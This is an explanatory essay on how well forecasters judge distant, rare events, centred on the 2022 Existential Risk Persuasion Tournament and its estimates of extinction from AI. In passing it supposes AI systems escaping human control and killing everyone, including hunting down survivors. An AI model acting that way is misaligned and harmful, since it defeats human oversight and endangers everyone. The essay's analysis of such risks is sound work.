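Forecasters score slightly better three years ahead than one year ahead, and much worse at five years. The five-year figures rest on only eight questions, so they mean very little. The three-year figures are misleading because each row contains different questions. Only a question written at least three years before its outcome can have a three-year score, and such questions tend to be about things that don't happen. That makes a good Brier score easier to get. A forecaster who knows only the base rate scores 0.25 when half of the events happen, but 0.09 when a tenth of them do.

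The same pattern appears on PredictionBook, an older and looser site where users judge their own questions. Charles Dillon analysed 47,548 of its predictions for Rethink Priorities in 2021. The average score (lower is better) was 0.162 for predictions less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. He doubts that people predict the distant future better than the near future. It may well be that forecasts on any one question get worse with distance, but long-running questions are easier overall, so averaging across questions hides the decline.

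Comparing forecasts made on the same question at different dates avoids this problem. niplav, a pseudonymous researcher, did so for both sites. With all questions mixed together, there was almost no relationship between how far ahead a forecast was made and its error (correlations of 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). Within a question, later forecasts were more accurate. niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing. One type of curve gave 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook, while another gave 75 days and less than one day. These estimates depend too much on the choice of curve for the data to settle the question.

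Dillon's analysis is more informative about the direction of people's mistakes. On both sites, events happened less often than users predicted, and the gap tended to grow with the horizon. When he fitted a correction to PredictionBook forecasts more than five years ahead, a forecast of 50% became about 32%. He doesn't recommend applying such a correction to other forecasts, and few people should, because the direction of the error varies. Tetlock's forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years by an average of 6 percentage points and underestimated border changes by 3. Still, people who write down a dramatic event and then estimate its probability seem prone to overestimate it, and the person with the 20% estimate should consider whether she has.

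### Does short-range skill carry over?

The good evidence on superforecasters' accuracy stops a little after one year. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from an unpublished Good Judgment Project report that shows roughly how often forecasters were on the right side of 50% at different times before the outcome. About 375 days ahead, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. He says this is at least compatible with their accuracy falling "fairly slowly" over longer horizons.

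A few later results reach about three years. By mid-2025, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament on extreme risks had resolved, and superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. No group selected as superforecasters yet has a score over ten years or more. The University of Waterloo's *The tournament* describes a project that will eventually provide one. It began in 2022 and asked superforecasters, specialists and members of the public for forecasts one, two and twenty years ahead, so the first twenty-year answers come due in 2042. Metaculus's *Forecasting Our World in Data* includes questions up to a hundred years ahead, but it pays for accuracy only on the one-year and three-year answers. For the rest, it rewards insightful comments.

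So a sceptic can fairly say that there is no evidence that superforecasters are good at long-range forecasting. The 2024 study tested people other than superforecasters, on questions its designers had picked to give forecasters a chance, and found that subject knowledge helped on one of two topics. No data support extrapolating from 375 days to 78 years. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that he knew of no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and occasional lucky guesses. He has since found some evidence, but only for nuclear weapons and borders.

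The opposing view is that some of the skill probably lasts. Tetlock and colleagues argue that giving a good record no weight requires certainty that something has wiped out its value, and such certainty is usually a mistake in forecasting. The Metaculus figures modestly support this view. Giving more weight to people with good records lowered the error by about 5% one month ahead and by more than 20% at one year and at three. Both predictions in each row cover the same questions, so differences in difficulty between short and long questions don't distort this comparison, though some of the gain may come from other adjustments in the formula.

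The superforecasters' advantage seems more likely to carry over partly to long-range questions than not at all. Much of it came from consistency, and it is hard to see why a consistent forecaster would become erratic when the date moves from next spring to 2100. That doesn't settle whether to prefer them to specialists. The only scores at 25 years come from one technical subject, where the specialists won, and one political subject, where neither group won. It isn't obvious which of these the question of AI extinction resembles more, because the answer depends both on how the technology works and on what governments and companies do with it.

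## Can a track record show skill at judging very rare events?

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.4%, and the specialists put it at 3%. The second estimate is more than seven times the first, a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention. But both are so low that on nearly every question where two people gave those answers, the event would not happen, and the results would give little reason to prefer one person to the other. The long wait until 2100 also makes forecasters hard to test, but rarity would be an obstacle even if the questions resolved next year, and anyone can calculate how large an obstacle it is.

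### How many questions it takes

Suppose Carla and David answer many independent questions about rare events. Carla always says 0.4% and David always says 3%, and one of them is right about how often such events happen.

Each time an event happens, it counts in David's favour by 7.5 to 1, because he gave it 7.5 times the probability that Carla did. Each time an event fails to happen, it counts in Carla's favour, but only by 1.027 to 1 (99.6% against 97%). These ratios multiply from one question to the next, so it is easier to add their logarithms. If David is right, the evidence for him grows on average by

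0.03 × ln(0.03/0.004) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.996) ≈ 0.035 per question.

Evidence of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of about 3.0, so it takes about 86 questions to get there. If Carla is right, the evidence for her grows by

0.004 × ln(0.004/0.03) + 0.996 × ln(0.996/0.97) ≈ 0.018 per question,

and it takes about 164.

These are averages, and luck matters a lot when events are so rare. After 86 questions, the possible results look like this:

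| Events that happened | Chance if 3% is right | Chance if 0.4% is right | Which forecast the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 71% | 0.4%, by about 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 19% | 24% | 0.4%, by about 1.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 4% | 3%, by about 6 to 1 |
| 3 or more | 48% | 0.5% | 3%, by at least 47 to 1 |

So even if David is right, there is about a one in four chance that the evidence will favour Carla, at least slightly.

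Brier scores take longer to separate them. When an event happens, Carla's squared error is 0.992 and David's is 0.941. She does only about 5% worse than he does, although she thought the event 7.5 times less likely. If David is right, his expected lead is (0.03 − 0.004)² = 0.000676 per question, but the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.052 × √(0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 0.0089. (The 0.052 is how much that difference changes when an event happens.) Statisticians usually want a lead of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously, which requires

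*n* = (2 × 0.00887 / 0.000676)² ≈ 690 questions.

Part of the increase from 86 to 690 comes from this stricter test. If the scorekeeper used logarithms but still asked for two standard errors, she would need about 400 questions. The IARPA tournament had a little over 500 questions. Most of them can't have been about events this rare, since about a fifth of the questions in one large sample ended in a change. Rare events also tend to cluster. A single war can bring a coup, a debt default and a famine, so 690 questions from the same few years may provide far fewer than 690 independent tests.

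The gap between 0.4% and 20% is much easier to test. On a series of similar questions, it would take about 5 questions to reach 20-to-1 evidence if 20% were right, and about 15 if 0.4% were right. If superforecasters habitually gave 0.4% to things that happen one time in five, it would have shown in their scores long ago. The person with the 20% estimate therefore can't attribute the disagreement to general carelessness with low probabilities. She has to believe that superforecasters are wrong about AI in particular, and their results on coups and elections are much weaker evidence about that.

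### Four years without extinction

Humanity has survived the more than four years since the 2022 tournament began, but this only slightly favours a 0.4% estimate of extinction risk by 2100 over a 20% estimate. If the yearly risk is constant over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the chance of surviving the first four years is 0.996^(4/78), or 99.98%, under the lower estimate and 0.80^(4/78), or 98.86%, under the higher one. Survival so far is therefore 1.011 times as likely under the lower estimate. Someone who thought in 2022 that the two estimates were equally likely to be right should now give the lower one a probability of 50.3%.

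Even survival to 2100 would favour a forecast of 0.4% over one of 20% by only 1.245 to 1 (99.6% against 80%). Surviving the first four years is even weaker evidence if the yearly risk rises as AI improves, since most of the 20% then lies ahead. It is stronger evidence against someone who expected the danger mainly in the 2020s. If the yearly risk is constant, someone who said 20% in 2022 should now say about 19.1% for the rest of the period, only because fewer years are left.

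The Brier score also fails to reward honest forecasts of extinction. It normally rewards honesty because a forecaster expects a penalty for an error in either direction, but nobody will be alive to penalize her for having put extinction too low. Only the penalty for putting it too high remains, which she minimizes by forecasting zero, whatever she believes. If humanity reaches 2100, the 0.4% forecast will score 0.000016, the 20% forecast will score 0.04, and a 0% forecast will score 0, the best possible result because lower scores are better.

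One proposed way round this is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends it for questions like these. The method gives forecasters a reason to take the question seriously, but it can't show whether the group as a whole is right.

### Are forecasts near zero well calibrated?

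If nobody can score forecasts of extinction, the next best evidence is how forecasters do on other unlikely events, but this also takes a lot of data. Suppose a forecaster has given 0.4% to many independent events and none has happened. She needs about 100 such questions to show with 95% confidence that events of this kind happen less than 3% of the time, and about 750 to show that they happen less than 0.4% of the time.

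The most encouraging evidence comes from the rounding study by Friedman and colleagues. In remarks published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that forecasters gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities, and he stressed the difference between a 5% chance and a 2% chance. Some of this gain arises because rounding to seven equal categories turns a forecast of 1% into 7%. If 1% was right, rounding raises the expected Brier score from 0.0099 to 0.0135, which is 36% worse. So forecasters who say 1% often have good reason not to say 7%, but that doesn't show they can tell 3% from 0.4%.

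It is less clear whether forecasts near zero tend to be too high or too low. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?*, a blogger's analysis of Metaculus forecasts, found that the site's users tended to give the least likely events too high a probability. Psychologists would expect this, because people in experiments overweight small chances. If superforecasters do the same, even 0.4% may be too high. But in the last days of a question in the IARPA tournament, superforecasters seem to have given unlikely events too low a probability.

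In a much larger study, published in PNAS in October 2026, a team led by Tel Aviv University psychologist Michael Gilead analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold). The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subject areas, and were made from hours to years before the outcome. An earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, describes them as highly calibrated. According to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, they were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Accuracy improved after that mainly because users became better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

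Good calibration overall can hide errors in particular areas. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, by the economist Tabarrok (2026), quotes a study abstract that mentions systematic over- and underestimation "in highly consequential areas". According to NEWSru.co.il, market users overestimated the probability of events related to military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of those related to elections. The Israeli newspaper Globes, which interviewed Gilead about the study, reports, for example, that security events the markets put at 75% happened only about 63% of the time.

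The study gives little support for concluding that forecasts of extinction from AI are also too high, even though AI is a technology and extinction would be a disaster. When Gilead's team looked more closely at war and peace, they found that users were more accurate about bad events than about good ones. Gilead suspects that people want peace and let this affect their judgement, even with money at stake. In that case, some of the overestimation comes from hope rather than exaggerated fear. Likewise, someone who overestimates the chance that a company will launch a product by June is expecting progress too soon, which is different from overestimating the product's danger. Gilead also told Globes that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics. These sites are open to anyone, so the results describe crowds in general rather than superforecasters.

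Prediction markets have a further problem with small probabilities. Globes mentions a Polymarket contract, then selling for 4 cents, that pays a dollar if the United States admits by the end of the year that aliens exist. A trader who is certain this won't happen can bet against it, but she has to tie up 96 cents for months to earn 4. Many traders won't bother, so the price can stay at 4 cents even if hardly anyone thinks the chance is that high. The problem would be far worse for a contract on extinction by 2100, since the money would be tied up for more than seventy years and a bet on extinction could never pay out.

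### Odds and percentages

People's answers about unlikely events also depend on how the question is asked. Along with its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public about extinction. Some answered in percentages and others in odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The estimates in odds were about a million times lower.

A commenter on the Institute's announcement of the results asked whether high estimates of AI risk were just an artefact of asking for percentages. A percentage sign may make people think of the range from 1% to 99%, where most everyday percentages lie, while odds remind them of lotteries. He wrote that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low and a one in a thousand chance feels high, although they are the same.

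An employee of the Institute, speaking for himself, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, but that he expected it to be weaker in the tournament because most of the specialists already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The commenter agreed but pointed out that a weaker effect could still be large. If using odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand instead of a million, 0.4% would become 1 in 250,000.

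Another commenter suspected that the examples affected the answers more than the format did. Respondents who answered in odds had apparently seen examples that included some very unlikely events, which alone could have lowered their answers. He proposed giving one group percentages with very unlikely examples, such as a newborn becoming president of the United States, and another group odds with ordinary examples, such as a coin toss, and offered a small bet on the result. Until somebody runs an experiment like this on specialists and superforecasters, nobody knows how much their estimates depend on being asked for in percentages.

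The survey shows that many members of the public have no settled estimate to report, so their answers deserve little weight in either format. It doesn't show which of the two answers is better. The person with the 20% estimate can test herself by asking whether "one in five" seems as reasonable to her as "20%". If it does, the format probably isn't the source of her number. If she would never have said "one in five" unprompted, she should trust her number less.

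Karger, the Institute's research director, said in a 2024 podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (the XPT is the 2022 tournament), a post the Institute co-wrote with Morris (2023), describes the Institute's plans for fixing this. According to the post, people usually treat a very small chance as zero, but once someone asks them to think about it, they tend to overestimate it.

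The post proposes testing whether forecasters with good records give consistent judgements of tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probability. The Institute was also trying out comparisons, in which a forecaster says whether a risk is larger or smaller than that of being struck by lightning. A reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested asking first for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say) and then for a number. He also suggested showing people what their answers imply. For example, someone who puts extinction from any biological cause at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% may not have meant to imply that natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk.

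All of these methods could make forecasts more consistent, and a contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong. But a perfectly consistent forecaster can still misjudge the risk from AI by a factor of ten, and skill in a simulated world may not transfer to a risk whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

### Yes-or-no questions and the size of losses

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who has written several books about rare events, has a more basic objection to using tournament records here. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), he and Tetlock distinguish yes-or-no predictions from situations in which the gain or loss can vary in size. Most of what people care about is of the second kind. They argue that rare, extreme events and errors in a forecaster's model do great damage in those situations but hardly affect yes-or-no predictions.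 For example, a question about whether a war will break out resolves as "yes" whether the war is small or catastrophic.

Two forecasters can have the same track record and still disagree widely about extreme outcomes. Suppose they always give the same chance of a war that kills more than 10 million people, so they always get the same score. Each believes that once the toll has passed 10 million, the chance that it will pass some higher number *x* is (10 million/*x*)^*α*, but one thinks that *α* is 2 and the other that it is 1.1. The first gives such a war a 0.016% chance of killing more than 800 million people, which is the tournament's threshold for catastrophe. The second gives it 0.8%, about fifty times as much. If no war can kill more than 8 billion people, their expected tolls for such a war are about 20 million and 59 million. Questions about whether wars pass 10 million deaths would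 not show which forecaster is right, however many were asked.

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), Taleb complains that economists and decision scientists too often treat binary forecasts and real-world payoffs as interchangeable. His objection has less force for extinction, because extinction either happens or doesn't, and the loss is always the same. It applies better to catastrophe, where 800 million deaths and 7 billion count as the same outcome. It also applies to using someone's forecasts of ordinary wars and accidents to infer how well they judge the worst ones.

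A tournament could partly answer the objection by asking a yes-or-no question about each of several death tolls, such as 10 million, 100 million and a billion. Together, the answers would show how large the forecaster thinks the losses could be. But events with higher death tolls are rarer, so the number of questions needed to test the answers soon becomes too large to be practical.

Asking about more thresholds might still improve the answers, even if nobody can score them. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the Institute's post, pointed out that the 2022 tournament asked about the death of 10% of humanity and about a surviving population below 5,000 (99.99994% dead), but about nothing in between. He guesses that many people who gave a probability of extinction were imagining the loss of 99% to 99.99% of humanity, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive. If he is right, some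 extinction estimates are too high, and asking about the levels in between would help correct them.

### Splitting a rare risk into steps

Defenders of forecasting tournaments can answer both Taleb and the sample-size problem by arguing that a rare disaster usually requires several earlier events, some of which happen often enough to test forecasters on. For example, companies might build AI systems that can do nearly all human work, people might lose control of them, and the systems might then kill everyone. The probability of extinction by this route is the probability of the first step, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both.

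If an extreme risk requires three equally likely steps, a total probability of 0.4% means about 16% per step, and 3% means about 31%. Getting 20-to-1 evidence for one forecaster over another takes roughly 45 to 50 independent questions when they say 16% and 31%, compared with 86 to 164 when they say 0.4% and 3%. Suitable questions are also easier to find, because events with a 16% or 31% chance are common. A forecaster's record on ordinary questions can then help show how well they judge the steps of an extreme risk that resemble those questions.

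This works only for some of the steps, because nobody can score the last one and the second can be tested only if the first has happened. Splitting can also introduce errors. Someone who gives each of seven steps a modest probability will end up with a tiny overall probability, but she may have overlooked other routes to the same disaster or that one step makes the next more likely. Grilo expects that splitting the extinction questions would produce lower estimates than asking directly. That could mean either that the direct estimates are too high or that the split ones leave something out.

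In an early attempt to find intermediate steps that resolve soon, the 2022 tournament asked short-range questions, such as how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by 2024. According to Morris and the Institute, specialists and superforecasters gave similar answers to many of these questions while disagreeing strongly about extinction. Where their answers were similar, the outcomes can't show which group is right about 2100. Such questions may still be useful, since Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that better forecasting could save a very large number of lives in expectation even if it improves judgement only one to five years ahead.

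If the person with the 20% estimate split it into three equally likely steps, each would have a probability of about 58%, compared with 16% for the superforecasters. Her real steps won't be equally likely, but if she writes down each one and its probability, she can see which ones account for most of the difference and whether any of them will resolve within a few years. If the whole disagreement is about what an uncontrollable AI would do to humanity, no question that resolves that soon will settle it.

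## What did superforecasters and specialists say about human extinction in 2022?

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.4% and the specialists' estimate of 3% both come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock applied for funding for it in the summer of 2021. Toby Ord had just published his personal estimates of the main risks to humanity, and some people were claiming to have foreseen the Covid pandemic. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about such risks but found none.

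The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. (Hadshar reverses the two numbers, but her own tables have 88 superforecasters.) Vox counted 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate and 15 in extreme risks generally. Two analysts decided who counted as a specialist by looking at each applicant's publications and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements.

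### Four stages and several prizes

Participants began by forecasting alone. Many of the 59 questions asked for probabilities by several dates up to 2100. The organisers had spent about six months on the definitions, because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" for anything from annoyance to extinction.

In the second stage, participants joined teams of 16, either all superforecasters or all specialists, where they could comment on each other's forecasts and revise their own. In the third stage, each team of superforecasters merged with a team of specialists to continue the debate, and the mixed teams wrote wikis explaining their forecasts. Finally, each team read another team's wiki, and everyone could revise their forecasts one last time. Matt Clancy writes that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. He used the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence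 of Technological Risk* (2023) to weigh the benefits of research against the danger of engineered pandemics.

Participants could win money for accurate answers about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. Team members also voted on each other's comments, with $1,000 prizes for the best. The Institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about 2050 and 2100 because the outcomes were too far off to wait for.

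### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions whose answers will come too late or never. They divide forecasters with good records into two teams that can't see each other's answers. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median.

Suppose the question is how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and Fiona, on the first team, answers 3%. The five people on the second team answer 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 10%, so their median is 2%. Fiona missed that median by one percentage point, so her squared error is 1. A teammate who answered 7% has a squared error of 25 and earns less. The organisers can calculate these scores the same afternoon.

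The calculation doesn't depend on what AI eventually does, but the method can still reward honesty because Fiona has to answer before she knows what the second team thinks. She knows that its members have good records, can read the same evidence and want the prize too. If she studies the question carefully and arrives at 3%, she has some reason to expect other careful people to arrive near 3%, so 3% is her best answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, one that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

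A group can also settle on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win only if they all give the same number. Anna, Bob and Charlie could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, none of them could do better by changing their answer alone. The same goes for 100 million. To rule out the answers that take less work, the researchers assume that Bob and Charlie know at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that everyone expects people who do it to reach the same answer. Then only 500 million can win. The second assumption is hard to accept for AI and extinction, since careful people had been reaching very different answers for years.

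Reciprocal scoring can also reward conformity. Suppose Fiona believes 20% but correctly expects the second team's median to be 0.5%. Answering 20% gives her a squared error of about 380, while answering 0.5% gives her zero, so she has a good reason to hide her opinion. If everyone on both teams privately believes 5% but thinks the others believe 0.5%, they will all answer 0.5% and win the full prize without anyone finding out that they agreed on 5%.

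Karger and colleagues reply that it isn't useful to expect bias from forecasters with strong records, since superforecasters have been well calibrated on subjects from elections to pandemics. That is reasonable for questions like those, but the dispute is about whether superforecasters are biased about extinction. The researchers also argue that someone who has read an article the other team may have missed would do best to ignore it. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Sharing information within a large team therefore solves much of this problem, but it works better for a single article than for years of experience with machine learning, which nobody can pass on in a comment.

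Reciprocal scoring did well in an experiment on questions with known outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring. They found no difference in accuracy between the two groups, and both beat a control group that had neither incentive. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect Covid deaths, and the researchers thought the ranking held up well in hindsight. Both studies are weak evidence of how well the method works for events 78 years away.

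In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecast for each long-range question and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the specialists would say. Only their predictions about the two groups' answers earned a reciprocal score. Fiona could give 20% as her own view and 0.5% as her guess about the superforecasters without hurting her score. This should have kept pressure to conform from affecting the published medians. But apart from the prizes for persuasive explanations, she had no financial reason to take care over her own long-range forecast. Discussing these incentives on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concludes that at some point one has to trust reasonable people with good records to answer honestly.

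### The medians

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Another pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 3.62% | 8.14% |

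The specialists in the first two rows come from all fields, and those in the other rows study the risk in question. The rows on pathogens have a lower threshold because the Institute's funders didn't want participants discussing how a pathogen could kill 10% of humanity or more, in case the discussion spread dangerous ideas. The Institute asked about those outcomes in a survey afterwards. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median was 0.8% for a catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction. For natural pathogens, the medians were 1% and 0.0018%. The organisers didn't ask about extinction from climate change because climate specialists had told them the probability was extremely low and the harm would come too slowly to count as a catastrophe.

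The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. In ratios, their estimates differed almost as much on nuclear extinction (7.4 times) as on AI extinction (7.9 times). They were much closer on pandemics that kill 1% of humanity, with ratios between 2 and 3.

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing their median for extinction by their median for catastrophe gives about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons, which is roughly how likely they thought each kind of catastrophe was to kill everyone. Alexander's explanation is that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI could hunt them down. For the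 AI specialists, the same calculation gives 25% for AI. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether anyone would survive it.

Specialists may exaggerate the danger they study. Nuclear specialists put the probability of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, compared with 0.19% among specialists in other fields, and AI specialists put the probability of AI extinction at 3%, compared with 2%. But this can explain only a small part of the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters, because even specialists in other fields gave AI extinction about five times the probability that superforecasters did.

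The gap on AI was even wider for earlier dates:

| Median probability by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, and specialists put it 200 times as high, at one in 5,000. Superforecasters thought more than 90% of the century's risk of AI extinction would come after 2050, while specialists thought a little over 60% would.

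The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to slightly less than 0.5%, about half their median for extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up, and some forecasters may have had other causes in mind, but the mismatch is still a reason not to read much into the second digit of their 0.38% median for AI.

Opinions also varied widely within each group. Among the third of all participants who were most worried about AI, the median estimate for AI extinction was 11%, compared with 0.115% among the least worried third. The person with the 20% estimate is therefore above the median of even the most worried third.

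The published margins of error can be misleading. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval is only twice the lower end. As a commenter on the Institute's announcement explained, the interval measures how precisely the sample estimates the median opinion of similar forecasters. It doesn't include each forecaster's own uncertainty, and it would be just as narrow if they had all made the same mistake.

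After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for the same people in the tournament itself. The specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. Someone who is nearly certain that such AI will exist by 2070 should compare her 20% with the 1%, which makes her estimate about 20 times the superforecasters' and not 50 times. (The survey asked about extinction from any cause, so the AI share of the 1% may be lower.)

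Despite superforecasters' low estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

### Opinions that hardly moved

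Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues report that neither group materially moved the other in four months, a result that has prompted several competing explanations. After hearing each other's arguments, superforecasters stayed near 0.4% and specialists near 3%. The medians therefore don't represent a consensus between the two groups, which matters to someone deciding whether to defer.

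People who gave high estimates for one risk, such as AI, also tended to give high estimates for others, such as pandemics and nuclear war. This would be odd if the estimates came only from detailed knowledge of each subject, since understanding language models is little help in judging missile defences. Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. They may also differ in how they use small percentages, in which case someone who says 1% where another person says 0.1% will do so for every risk. Either way, the specialists' higher figure for AI seems to reflect more than their knowledge of AI.

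### Predicting other people's answers

Participants who were best at predicting what others would say gave lower estimates of every extreme risk. Among the fifth of superforecasters who scored highest on this skill, called reciprocal scoring, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI specialists, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI specialists. If people who are better at predicting others' answers are also better at predicting events, these lower estimates deserve extra weight. Hadshar cites some evidence that the two skills are correlated on short-range questions.

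There are good reasons not to make much of this. The top fifth consisted of 16 superforecasters and only 5 AI specialists. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than specialists overall, but only because they predicted other superforecasters better. The two groups predicted specialists about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may simply have known what their friends thought.

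People also tend to assume that others think as they do, and on these questions that habit helped anyone with a low estimate. Suppose one participant's estimate is 0.1% and another's is 10%, and each expects the superforecasters to agree with her. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so the first misses it by about 0.3 percentage points and the second by about 9.6. The first gets a far better score, though neither knows anything about other people's opinions. If the superforecasters had believed 10%, the second would have scored better. The journal article found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, as one would expect if they assumed others thought as they did.

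So a good reciprocal score shows that someone understood the other participants, but it is very weak evidence about AI. The person with the 20% estimate can still learn from comparing her guess with the actual forecasts. If she would have guessed that the superforecasters' median was around 5%, she has misjudged how unusual her view is and may have been hearing mostly from people who agree with her.

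### What participants complained about

Several participants were unimpressed by how much the others knew about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any specialist he met, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He wrote that many superforecasters took recent progress for the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He stressed that he had met only a small fraction of the participants.

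A participant from the other side, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, broadly agreed with McCluskey but thought it was the worried camp that had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with its best critics. Both could be right, in which case neither 0.4% nor 3% reflects much technical knowledge, and the case for deferring to either is weaker. But another reader argued that the case for AI extinction is simple enough for a ten-year-old to follow, and that the superforecasters had probably understood it and found it implausible.

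Alexander checked the participants' competence on questions with plenty of historical data. He estimated that past plagues imply about a 20% chance of a natural pandemic killing 1% of humanity by 2100, and judged the specialists' 8% and the superforecasters' 4% reasonable given modern medicine. He is probably right that neither group was foolish, but the superforecasters' figure was still about half the specialists', so the groups also differed on events with precedents.

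Others complained that there was little real debate. McCluskey thought the organisers spread the arguments too thinly by asking everyone to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions, and would have preferred to concentrate on the few that mattered most for AI. One participant said that one question about pandemics took him about 90 minutes, and that replies to his comments usually took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another said that only about a third of his group joined in. He also believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster, which he said he wasn't. A biology specialist found it hard to explain why they expected worse pandemics, partly because of the rules against sharing dangerous information, and on AI "just went with what everyone else was predicting". That answer wouldn't have affected the AI specialists' 3%, but it may have been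 included in the 2% from specialists in other fields, which would make the 2% weaker independent support for the higher figure.

These few comments come from people who chose to post them, and satisfied participants had less reason to do so. The organisers responded to the complaint about shallow debate by running a second, smaller project on AI alone, in which people spent 50 to 100 hours. Karger says they understood each other's arguments well by the end but still barely converged. He sees no evidence that they would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

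### Who took part

The specialists were not a random sample of people in their fields, as the organisers say in their report. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The movement has long treated preventing extinction as a priority, and people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of preventing one, so some overlap between the movement and the specialists is unavoidable. But members of one movement read the same authors, so their estimates are less independent than 80 separate opinions would be. Karger told Vox that worried participants mentioned deferring to work by Ord and by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

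Specialists also dropped out more often, with 51% leaving before the end compared with 19% of superforecasters. A commenter on the Institute's announcement suggested that the specialists who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so easier to persuade that the end of the world might be near. One person who left, neither a specialist nor a superforecaster, said that having to restate his scepticism for some sixty questions had felt "a bit like a push poll". If sceptical specialists felt the same way and left, the median forecast of those who remained is too high. One way to check would be to compare the first-round forecasts of those who left with those of the people who stayed.

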